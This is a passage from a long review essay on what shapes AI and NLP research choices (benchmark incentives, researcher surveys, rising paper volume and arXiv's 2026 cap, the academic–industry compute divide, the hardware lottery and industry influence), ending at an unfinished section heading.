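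The interviews show researchers adapting their projects to the stage of their career. Several said that early on they had hedged against riskier, longer projects by also taking ones that were likely to succeed. They mostly regarded these safer projects as low-status, although one joked that sorting their own papers by citations would put the safer projects at the top. A mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "just push numbers" and was happy to "let the grad students do that".

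A small calculation shows why a student might agree to it. Suppose she has 48 months. A benchmark project takes four months and has a 60% chance of producing an accepted paper, while an open-ended project takes 16 months and has a 50% chance. (All of these figures are invented.)

| How she spends 48 months | Expected papers | Chance of no paper at all |
|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmark projects | 7.2 | about 1 in 60,000 |
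| 3 open-ended projects | 1.5 | 1 in 8 |
| 8 benchmark projects and 1 open-ended project | 5.3 | about 1 in 3,000 |

An employer who counts papers will prefer the student with 12 benchmark projects. An employer who values one open-ended paper as much as five benchmark papers will see little difference, since 1.5 open-ended papers would count as much as 7.5 benchmark papers. But a student who works only on open-ended projects has a one in eight chance of finishing without a paper. She might reasonably choose benchmark projects for this reason alone, even if every employer she applies to admires originality. The mixed plan resembles the hedge that the interviewees described.

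### Waves of similar papers, and the software behind them

Interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper introduces a method, many researchers apply it to one task or benchmark after another, in what Gururaja and colleagues call the "exploit" phase. Once the obvious applications run out, such papers become harder to publish, and work on the method's flaws, such as bias or wasted computation, becomes more prominent. This "explore" phase lasts until someone finds the next method.

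This cycle suggests that benchmarks may not hold researchers on the same problems indefinitely. A student who joins during the exploit phase has many quick projects to choose from, while one who joins two years later may find that such results no longer surprise reviewers. Interviewees also saw some value in the first wave, because it reveals which seemingly obvious ideas fail. They disagreed about how to classify the trend of training ever larger models. Some called it an easy recipe, while a minority argued that it was difficult and had produced real surprises.

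Software gives researchers another reason to stay close to current methods. Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea's success depends partly on whether it suits the available chips. Gururaja and colleagues describe a similar "software lottery", in which researchers choose methods partly because existing tools make them easy to use. One interviewee recalled spending about 90% of their time re-implementing other people's papers. By the time of the interviews, most people could download the code and often the trained model too. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, cited BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Only two other papers had ever reached 20% in a single year. Some of the papers that cited BERT may not have used it.

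The benefits of shared software also draw researchers toward work that fits the standard tools. Interviewees said that new students could now begin research within a few weeks instead of six months, and that checking other people's results had become easier. But a researcher whose idea does not fit the standard tools must build her own while competing with people who did not have to. Even the interviewees who most disliked Python used it for most of their research, because other programming languages lacked the tools.

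### What researchers believe, and what they think others believe

Michael and colleagues found that researchers generally disapprove of benchmarks, even though benchmarks influence so much research. They asked people whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, then asked them to predict what percentage of active NLP authors would agree.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
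|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% | below 59% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

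Respondents also chose where they thought the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. Problem formulation and task design was the most popular answer, with 33%. Only 12% had predicted that it would be the most popular.

Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field misjudged one another's opinions. They suggest that an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she wrongly thinks the community does not value it. If many people make the same mistake, a topic could stay unpopular even though most of them would welcome papers on it. Michael and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had dropped a topic for this reason.

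Part of the gap may come from guesswork. Respondents predicted agreement in bands of 20 percentage points, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the bands, so random guesses would average 50%. The average prediction for scaling was close to this, at 47%, and individual predictions varied widely, so respondents may have been unsure how popular the view was. Guesswork cannot explain every gap, however. Exactly half of respondents thought that most research on building explainable models was on the wrong track, so random guesses would have averaged the correct figure, but the average prediction was 36%.

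The answers also don't show what the 88% were criticising. The statement was about "the field", so a respondent could agree with it and still consider her own benchmark papers worthwhile. She could also dislike the emphasis on benchmarks but work on them because reviewers expect it. Michael and colleagues point out that the 67% who called most published work dubious may have meant that it was unsound or only that it was unimportant.

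The sample has weaknesses too. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified, and 37% of them had heard of the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer a survey about controversies. Academics, who made up 73% of the sample, were much more likely than people in industry to say that companies had too much influence (82% versus 58%).

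Some of the answers are probably out of date. In 2022, the prominent examples of scaling were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the 17% figure is a poor guide to current opinion. The newer models also don't show whether the 17% were right, because the statement was about existing techniques and developers have since added new ones.

A newer survey suggests that dissatisfaction with evaluation has persisted. For a report on the future of AI research, 475 people answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research, and 8% disagreed. Asked for the biggest obstacle, 40% chose a lack of suitable evaluation methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18% the cost and time involved.

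Respondents could skip topics, and those who cared most about evaluation may have been more likely to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The question also differs from the one in 2022. Someone who thinks evaluation lacks rigour may want better benchmarks rather than fewer, and the AAAI report suggests more community-developed benchmarks as a possible remedy. Many of Gururaja's interviewees also considered benchmarks necessary, and nearly all found them increasingly insufficient.

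They were dissatisfied partly because models had begun to master benchmarks very quickly. One interviewee recalled that researchers spent about 20 years improving programs that label the parts of speech in a sentence. Newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months. This matters to a student choosing a project, because one that takes 16 months may outlast the benchmark it targets. Short-lived benchmarks also create demand for new ones, and interviewees noticed that building datasets had gained respect.

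### A few datasets and one dominant approach

Researchers often keep using a dataset long after its original purpose no longer matters to them. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which researchers have used thousands of times as a simple classification task. The people who supplied the data saw no significant decrease in obesity or diabetes from taking part in research. If papers are counted by dataset, those that test classifiers on this one may look like medical research, but they are usually about classification.

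Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster measured reuse more broadly in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They found that between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the field as a whole relied heavily on datasets from a few elite institutions. This is good evidence that researchers' choice of tests was concentrated, but weaker evidence about their choice of problems, because two researchers can use the same dataset to study different questions. The concentration also has an innocent explanation, since each paper that uses a dataset gives later authors another result to compare with.

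*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a stronger claim by Koch and Peterson (2024), that benchmarks helped deep learning (neural networks with many layers) displace rival approaches to machine learning. Several of these, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded rapidly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks suiting methods that improve reliably with more data and computation. When high-status publication requires a record score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

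The timing fits their account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that researchers abandoned the other methods because deep learning worked better. In that case, benchmarks would have worked as intended. Nobody tested how good the abandoned methods could have become with the same investment, which we would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

The history of neural networks supports both sides. Some of Gururaja's interviewees complained that funders who insisted on immediate results had left neural networks underfunded until 2011. But in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. He thinks that without such benchmarks the community might have taken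 many more years to accept deep learning. If both accounts are right, benchmarks make it harder to win support for a method while it is weak and much easier once it is strong, so the method's survival until then depends on someone being willing to fund it despite low scores.

ImageNet is also the best example of how a benchmark can help outsiders. A researcher with an unfashionable method did not have to persuade critics by argument, because the critics already trusted the test. In the older NLP community, where people judged work through personal contact, someone without contacts would presumably have found it harder to gain acceptance. Interviewees who welcomed benchmarks said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas and had helped the field give up elegant methods that performed badly. A shared score also lets a new paper start from the best previous result,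 so progress is more cumulative than in a series of separate demonstrations.

That openness may have declined. One interviewee recalled that nobody used to expect an academic system to match Google's accuracy, because everyone knew Google had more data, but said that reviewers had come to expect it. Anyone can submit to a public leaderboard, but a competitive entry may cost more than most groups can afford.

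### More papers, and the arXiv cap

The number of papers has grown greatly since these interviews. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports monthly submissions to arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and other fields as well as machine learning.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

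These figures imply growth of about 10% a year up to 2024 and about 40% a year afterwards. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew even faster, increasing more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Authors can list a paper in more than one category, so some of this increase may come from adding the AI label to work they would have done anyway.

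On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month in all fields. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap and explains that people used to be able to produce independent papers only so fast, and that AI tools have put this constraint in doubt. arXiv had already tightened its rules on review articles and position papers in computer science. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv blamed language models for making papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results.

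The cap of two papers a month will probably have little direct effect on which problems people choose, because it allows 24 a year, more than most researchers write. It also applies only to the submitter, so telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy, expects large collaborations to share out the submissions. A group of five could still post 120 papers a year. The cap matters more to someone who works alone with AI tools, and rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is letting its volunteer moderators' time determine how much science enters the record.

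It is harder to establish whether the pressure to publish many papers pushes researchers towards quick, well-specified projects. Interviewees in 2022 and 2023 thought it did, telling Gururaja and colleagues that junior researchers had to publish more, which sped up research and reinforced existing norms because unconventional work takes longer to set up. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Kyunghyun Cho says researchers could evaluate models much better if they did not "lazily maximize the number of publications".

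The AAAI report offers a possible example from research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs interact. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the programs learn by trial and error, became the largest area of that field. The report suggests this was partly because people could develop experiments fairly quickly and without expensive hardware. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, who also say the area lacks a clear unifying direction. But they present no data on why people joined it, and many may have found it interesting.

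arXiv's complaints about quality are weaker evidence still. 闻乐 reports that it has seen more thin papers of narrow scope, as well as "salami papers", in which authors slice one project into several publications. An author who slices a project has changed how she publishes it without changing her problem. Thin papers could also have increased because AI made them cheaper to write, even if nobody felt more pressure to publish.

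None of these sources follows individual researchers to see whether those under more pressure choose shorter projects. A study could test this by comparing the same people before and after they get a permanent job, when the pressure usually falls. The comparison would be imperfect, because people also gain students, money and experience at about the same time.

AI tools could widen or narrow the gap in output between benchmark projects and open-ended ones. In the earlier example, benchmark projects produced 4.8 times as many papers. If AI cuts a benchmark project from four months to one and an open-ended project from 16 months to eight, the ratio doubles to 9.6. If the benchmark project still takes one month but the open-ended project takes only two, the ratio falls to 2.4. Benchmark projects are probably easier to automate because a benchmark gives an AI agent a score to work towards, so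 their advantage may grow at first. But conferences accept a limited share of submissions. If everyone uses the same tools to produce more benchmark papers, each paper becomes less likely to be accepted and less likely to impress an employer.

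## How access to computing power shapes what gets studied

Reviewers who expect a university group to match Google's results may be asking for experiments the group lacks the hardware to run. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) named the gap in computing power between large companies and most universities the "compute divide".

The divide could lead academics to leave questions that require training large models to companies. To find out how training data affects a large language model's abilities, for example, researchers have to train several large models and compare them. As this becomes more expensive, academics may turn to problems that need few chips, or study models that companies have already trained and released.

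*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) presents the fullest case that limited access to computing power changes what academics study. This claim requires separate evidence that academics lack chips and that the shortage changes their choice of topics, because they could keep their topics despite a shortage or change them for other reasons.

### What a university group can run

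For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 what hardware they could use for a project. Respondents could typically use four graphics processors (GPUs) for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud, which costs more than owning them. A university could buy a machine with eight A100s, a data-centre chip, for less than $200,000, while reserving such a machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

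Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to pre-train various models on such hardware. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a large, general dataset. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run. These are their estimates for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with the fastest settings they found:

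| Parameters in the model | Days on four A100s | Days on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 |

Testing whether removing some of the training data changes a model's behaviour requires at least two training runs. With four A100s, this would take 36 days for the model with 1 billion parameters and 340 days for the one with 6.9 billion. If a researcher also repeated each run to check that the difference was not due to chance, the experiment at the larger size would take up most of a doctorate.

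Khandelwal and colleagues find these results encouraging because academics commonly assume that they can't pre-train models at all. The developers of the 1-billion-parameter model used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, but the faster settings need only 72 GPU-days. Only 17% of respondents ran pre-training experiments, on models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Some of the others may have avoided such projects because they overestimated how much compute they would need. If so, researchers' choice of problems depends on their beliefs about compute as well as on the compute they have.

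The survey was small, and because it reached people through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, it may have attracted researchers who were unhappy with their hardware. Only 10% of respondents had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre chip. Respondents to a similar survey today would have faster chips, but companies have faster chips now too.

The divide has causes besides money. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that many leading company laboratories belong to cloud providers. They also suggest that academics may be less interested in expensive projects, since a small improvement in a well-explored area can be valuable to a company but offer little new insight. Where this is true, academics would leave the area even if they had enough computing power to stay.

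### Who trains the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the training compute of 650 notable machine learning models, each against others from the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the models in the top quarter by compute in the early 2010s, but about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

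The largest academic models also use far less compute than the largest industry models. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data, as language models do) from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which processes protein sequences. Its training ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but still took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

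These figures are old, but the trend has continued. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. This only indirectly shows who has the most compute, because it counts models rather than chips.

Academics' share of large models can also fall even if they train as many as before. In an invented example, if they trained 13 of 20 large models in one period and 13 of 130 in the next, their share would fall from 65% to 10%. Few academics ever trained a notable model, so the figures are strong evidence about who can build the largest systems but weak evidence about what most academics study.

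China is a partial exception, since its research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues say that its government-sponsored laboratories have unusually generous funding and compute. This suggests that public money can enable researchers outside companies to keep working on large models.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in papers at NeurIPS 2021. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The caption refers to 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, with enough information to estimate training compute for 109 models. The larger number is probably the size of the whole conference, since elsewhere they give 65 papers as 2.8% of that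 year's total. If so, the comparison rests on far fewer papers than the caption suggests.

### Whether academics leave expensive subfields

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the 25 largest subfields of machine learning using about 1.2 million publications. Between 2012 and 2021, the share of papers written only by academics fell more in subfields where the use of compute-related words in abstracts increased more.

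Besiroglu and colleagues report the size of this effect in two ways. Their fitted line has a slope of −0.122, so a 10% increase in compute-related words goes with a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in the academic-only share. But they write that a 10% increase corresponds to a 1.73% decrease. The two figures agree if 1.73% is a relative decrease from a share of about 70%, because 1.73% of 70 is 1.2. They do not say whether they meant this. By the slope, a 50% increase in a subfield's compute-related words would go with a fall of about six points, which is a modest change over nine years.

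The words are a rough measure of compute because the list includes general words such as "size", "days", "engineering" and "memory" alongside "GPU" and "trillion". Papers about "long short-term memory", a type of neural network popular in that decade, presumably counted as compute-related whatever hardware they used. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the overall pattern held under reasonable changes to the list.

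Cause and effect could also run the other way. Suppose that company authors use compute-related words twice as often as academics, and that companies enter a subfield because it has become profitable. If the academic share falls from 80% to 60%, the average number of such words rises from

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4,

an increase of 17%. The subfield now looks more compute-intensive and less academic, although no academic has left and no project needs more chips. This is another composition effect.

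Another problem with the academic-only category is that it excludes professors' papers with even one co-author from a company such as Google. Ahmed and Wahed estimate that the rise of deep learning led companies to publish about 41 more papers a year with universities at each major AI conference, but only about eight more on their own. This suggests that many academics worked with companies to stay in subfields that need a lot of computing power.

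Ahmed and Wahed have the strongest design for studying who gained and lost. They collected 171,394 papers from 10 AI conferences and 47 other computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. In 2012, a neural network trained on graphics processors unexpectedly won the ImageNet contest. To estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without this win, they combined other conferences into a weighted average that had followed the same trend before 2012. They then estimated the effect as the difference between this average and the actual numbers.

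| Group of authors | Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The losses are measured against the estimated alternative, so lower-ranked universities may still have published more than they did before 2012. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51–200 lost ground as well. They also repeated the analysis for software engineering conferences and for AI conferences with a false starting date of 2009. Neither test showed a significant effect, which makes it more credible that deep learning caused the divergence.

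It is less clear that compute was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed explain that large companies could also pay higher salaries and had large private datasets. They tried to isolate the effect of compute with OpenAI's annual estimates of the compute used by the best-known models. But these estimates give only one number per year, the same for every organisation, so anything else that rose quickly after 2012, including salaries, could have produced similar results.

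In abstracts from one AI conference between 2012 and 2018, large technology companies gave more weight to deep learning terms than universities did. Universities ranked 301–500 gave more weight to older methods, such as support vector machines, and to computational cost. Researchers may have chosen methods that suited their hardware, but the same pattern would appear if few people at these universities had trained in deep learning. This comparison did not follow individual researchers over time, so it cannot show whether any of them switched methods.

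### Studying models that others have trained

Besiroglu and colleagues expected academics who could not train large models to study released ones instead. As evidence, they counted NeurIPS papers that studied one released model, BERT, excluding papers that only used it for comparison. The number rose from 20 in 2019 to 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021, or from 1.4% to 2.8% of the conference's papers over the whole period.

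This only weakly supports their account. BERT was still new in 2019, so the number of papers about it was bound to start low, and the count includes papers by company researchers. It also can't show what the academic authors would have studied otherwise.

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort papers on foundation models by the stage of development they studied. About 49% of papers dealt with inference (running a trained model), 36% with adapting or analysing a model after its initial training, and 13% with pre-training. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download.

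Of these 6,517 papers, 4,851 had senior authors at universities. Even if those included every pre-training paper, roughly 80% of them would still be about models that someone had already trained, so academic research on foundation models is mostly work on existing models.

Lack of compute is one likely reason researchers study existing models instead of training new ones, but these models are also worth studying in their own right. Millions of people use them, and nobody fully understands how they work. A researcher with enough compute to train a new model might still choose to study an existing one.

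### Four chips per paper

Hao and colleagues also examined how much hardware researchers use. They collected 34,828 papers accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, of which 5,889 were about foundation models. For some analyses they added 751 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers and removed 123 duplicates, leaving 6,517 papers.

Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Pre-training papers used more GPUs than others, which was the only statistically significant difference between types of work. Hao and colleagues found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company.

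Chip counts don't reflect large differences in speed, however. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four RTX 3090s, which are desktop chips, would take 77 days to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, while four H100s would take eight days. When Hao and colleagues measured compute in operations per second rather than number of chips, industry dominated the top of the range.

The data are also incomplete, since only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs used. To check the figures, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, who had written 312 papers. They could compare the survey answers with the text for 140 of those papers.

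| GPUs reported in the survey, compared with the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| More | 65 (46%) |
| The same | 54 (39%) |
| Fewer | 21 (15%) |

Some authors explained that they had run experiments they left out of the paper. The software that extracted the data also missed many numbers. For 288 papers, authors told Hao and colleagues how many GPUs they had used, but the software found a number in only 116. The median of four GPUs is therefore a reasonable guide to the hardware that authors report, but probably an underestimate of what they use.

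Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, have newer data on language research from 13,921 papers at three conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 5,360 gave both the type and number of GPUs. They calculated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by each GPU's maximum speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four A100s.

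This 14-fold increase is small compared with the growth at the top of the field. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, which amounts to 12 doublings in five years, or a factor of about 4,000. The comparison is imperfect because training compute also depends on how long the chips run, but longer runs are very unlikely to explain a difference of almost 300 times.

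Unlike Hao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that papers involving industry used clearly more powerful hardware, even after controlling for year, conference and topic. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues took chip speed into account and checked every author for industry involvement, whereas Hao and colleagues used only the senior author's affiliation. A paper by a professor and two Google employees could therefore count as academic in Hao and colleagues' study but as involving industry in Chen and colleagues' study.

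Hardware also varied by topic. Papers on language-model agents, models that write code, and language modelling reported the most hardware, while those on syntax, sentiment and discourse reported less. A researcher with one old GPU can still study syntax, but these figures can't show whether limited hardware leads people to choose such topics.

Researchers gain little recognition from having more chips. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much computing capability ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. They compared each paper with others on the same topic from the same year, so their result doesn't rule out a larger gain in citations from moving to a topic that needs more computing power.

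### Limited by compute, or content with less

A researcher whose papers all use four GPUs may have had ideas that needed more. Suppose she has four GPUs and ten ideas, three of which need 64. She writes papers about the other seven, and readers can't tell that she dropped three. A colleague with the same hardware has seven ideas, all of which can be studied with four GPUs. Their publication records look the same, although compute affected only the first researcher's choice of problems.

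Asking researchers about projects they rejected can help show whether access to computing power shaped their choices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did this in a survey of American AI researchers, published in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly in June 2022.

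Respondents were more concerned about talent than about compute. Ninety percent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also rejected projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute.

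CSET concluded that compute is not the main constraint on most AI researchers. This seems right for the people it surveyed, for whom talent mattered more, but compute still affected their work. In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and 57% had rejected a project for this reason at least once. This is the most direct evidence available that compute affects problem choice.

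Access to compute may have influenced even some of the 43%. One respondent would have liked more resources but described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and said there were enough such projects for several lifetimes. Someone who thinks this way seldom has to reject projects that need a lot of compute, because she doesn't seriously consider them.

Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, but Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may use slower chips. An A100 provides more than four times as much computation per hour as an RTX 3090, based on the speeds that Khandelwal and colleagues list.

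The survey has other limits. Its respondents amount to less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's contact list, and it took place before ChatGPT came out. The results of a newer survey by Khandelwal and colleagues are less reassuring. In that survey, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at three out of five or lower. Some of them chose the midpoint, but Khandelwal and colleagues also conclude that most respondents would run experiments that need more computing power if they had the hardware.

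Limited compute can also count against researchers in peer review. A respondent to the CSET survey complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the compute to run more. The Conference on Language Modeling tries to counter this by asking reviewers, in guidelines that Hao and colleagues reproduce, to remember that most researchers lack access to large-scale compute and to take a chance on small-scale results that may not hold for larger models.

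Governments have responded by offering researchers public computing resources, but these may not reach the researchers with the least access to computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Gelles and colleagues found that the people most worried about compute were those who already used a lot of it, and warn that these researchers might be the first to take up any new supply.

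Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss initiative to provide 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. A public programme that large would be a good test of whether compute changes what people study. If lack of compute keeps academics away from pre-training, Swiss researchers should move towards it faster than similar researchers elsewhere. If they mostly run their existing projects on the faster machines, other factors, such as skills or interests, probably matter more.

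### Cloud credits and donated hardware

How researchers receive compute may matter as well as how much they receive. Companies often give them credits to spend on the company's own cloud or models, while other programmes provide chips or time on a supercomputer. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) compared these arrangements in 104,226 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers came from many sciences, but about 80% were in computer science.

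They used language models to extract funding information from each paper's acknowledgements and to classify how the paper used foundation models. They also recorded whether a model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Access to the parameters affects which questions researchers can study, because they can examine or change the internal workings of an open-weight model but can usually only send inputs to a closed one and study its outputs.

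About 82% of papers with no identified funding involved an open-weight model. After controlling for field, year, funding source and industry authors, Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve one, while papers acknowledging hardware donations or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to do so.

Credits may steer researchers towards closed models, since they can spend credits only on one company's platform but can run any downloadable model on their own chips. But the figures show only an association, and researchers may choose the model first. For example, a linguist who has already decided to study GPT might apply for OpenAI credits, and her paper would then add to the association even though the credits did not influence her choice.

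The result for credits is also fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged them, and the difference fell to 1.9 points when Trišović and Sivaloganathan controlled for model size, which suggests that researchers used credits partly to access larger models, many of them closed. Among the 61,689 papers with complete information about authors' countries, the difference fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

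Their data show more clearly that work on existing models is growing. Between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of papers that modified or built on a model fell from 17.0% to 14.9%, while the share that used one unchanged rose from 17.8% to 21.4%. Reliance on closed models grew fastest in poorer countries. Among Global South papers that used or built on a model, the share relying on one available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4% to 10.0%. Such an interface may be the only practical way for a researcher without chips to work with a large model, but it doesn't let them study what happens inside it.

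### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how the available chips affect which ideas look promising to all researchers, including those at a laboratory with unlimited money, which still has to use the chips that exist. This effect is distinct from the compute divide, which affects who can pursue an idea.

Suppose a new type of model needs only a tenth as many operations as the standard type. Current chips are designed for the standard type, and run the new one at 5% of their usual speed. Training then takes

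(1/10) ÷ 0.05 = 2

times as long. A researcher who tries the new model will find it slower and may reasonably give it up, although it would be ten times as fast on chips that suited it.

Neural networks are the best-known example of computing power shaping what gets studied. The basic idea was decades old by 2012, but large networks were too slow to be practical until researchers began training them on graphics processors, originally developed for video games. A researcher who rejected neural networks in 2005 may have been responding sensibly to the hardware of the time.

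*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Most language models are transformers, and chip makers now optimise their products for transformers. This could discourage work on alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another. Hooker likewise expected specialised chips to make it more expensive to pursue ideas outside the mainstream.

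It is hard to test how often good ideas fail for lack of suitable hardware. Historians can find ideas that failed on old hardware and succeeded on new hardware, but they have no evidence of how well other ideas would have worked if suitable hardware had existed. Specialising hardware can also be efficient. If transformers are the best design, chips that suit them speed up research without excluding anything valuable.

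Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to produce those chips. A doctoral student who followed this advice would take a considerable risk, since she might need to publish several papers before the chips arrived.

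## Industry authors, industry money and the direction of research

Apart from their computing power, companies affect AI research by employing authors, funding professors' projects, building most of the leading models and hiring new graduates. Someone who says that industry dominates AI research could mean any of these four things, and the four have not all moved in the same direction since about 2020.

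### Four ways to measure industry's role

The best-known figures come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, an announcement from Thompson's institute, MIT IDE, says that companies increasingly control the chips, data and skilled colleagues that AI researchers need most.

Most of the article's data end in 2020 or 2021. Newer figures on models and hiring come from two editions of Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, *The 2025 AI Index Report* and *AI Index Report 2026*. For funding, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counts papers whose authors acknowledge money from a company.

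| What the figures count | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading conferences with a company author | 22% (2000), 38% (2020) | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| Papers at ten conferences that acknowledge company funding | 4% (2016), 11% (2020), 9% (2022) | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| The ten largest models | 11% (2010), 96% (2021) | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| Notable models | 60% (2023), 92% (2025) | Stanford HAI |
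| New AI PhDs from North American universities who join companies | 21% (2004), almost 70% (2020) | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada who join companies | 77% (2022), 65% (2024) | Stanford HAI |

Companies' lead in building models is the clearest trend. In 2025, companies built 87 of the 95 notable models without a university partner, and universities alone built one. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for example because they advance the state of the art or attract many citations. The figures for the largest models are three-year averages.

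Industry's share of new PhDs fell between 2022 and 2024 because nearly all the growth in hiring was in academia. Companies hired 280 new PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145.

Companies are producing fewer of the most cited AI papers. Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 100 most cited papers of 2022 to industry, but six of those of 2024. It counts joint papers between companies and universities separately. One likely reason for the decline is that companies publish less about their best systems. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

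The share of papers with company authors also depends heavily on which papers a study includes. Industry produced 11.5% of all AI publications in computer science in 2024, compared with 38% at leading conferences in 2020 and the 55% that Birhane and colleagues found among highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019. The studies count joint papers differently too, so these figures don't form a single trend.

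### Company money in the acknowledgements

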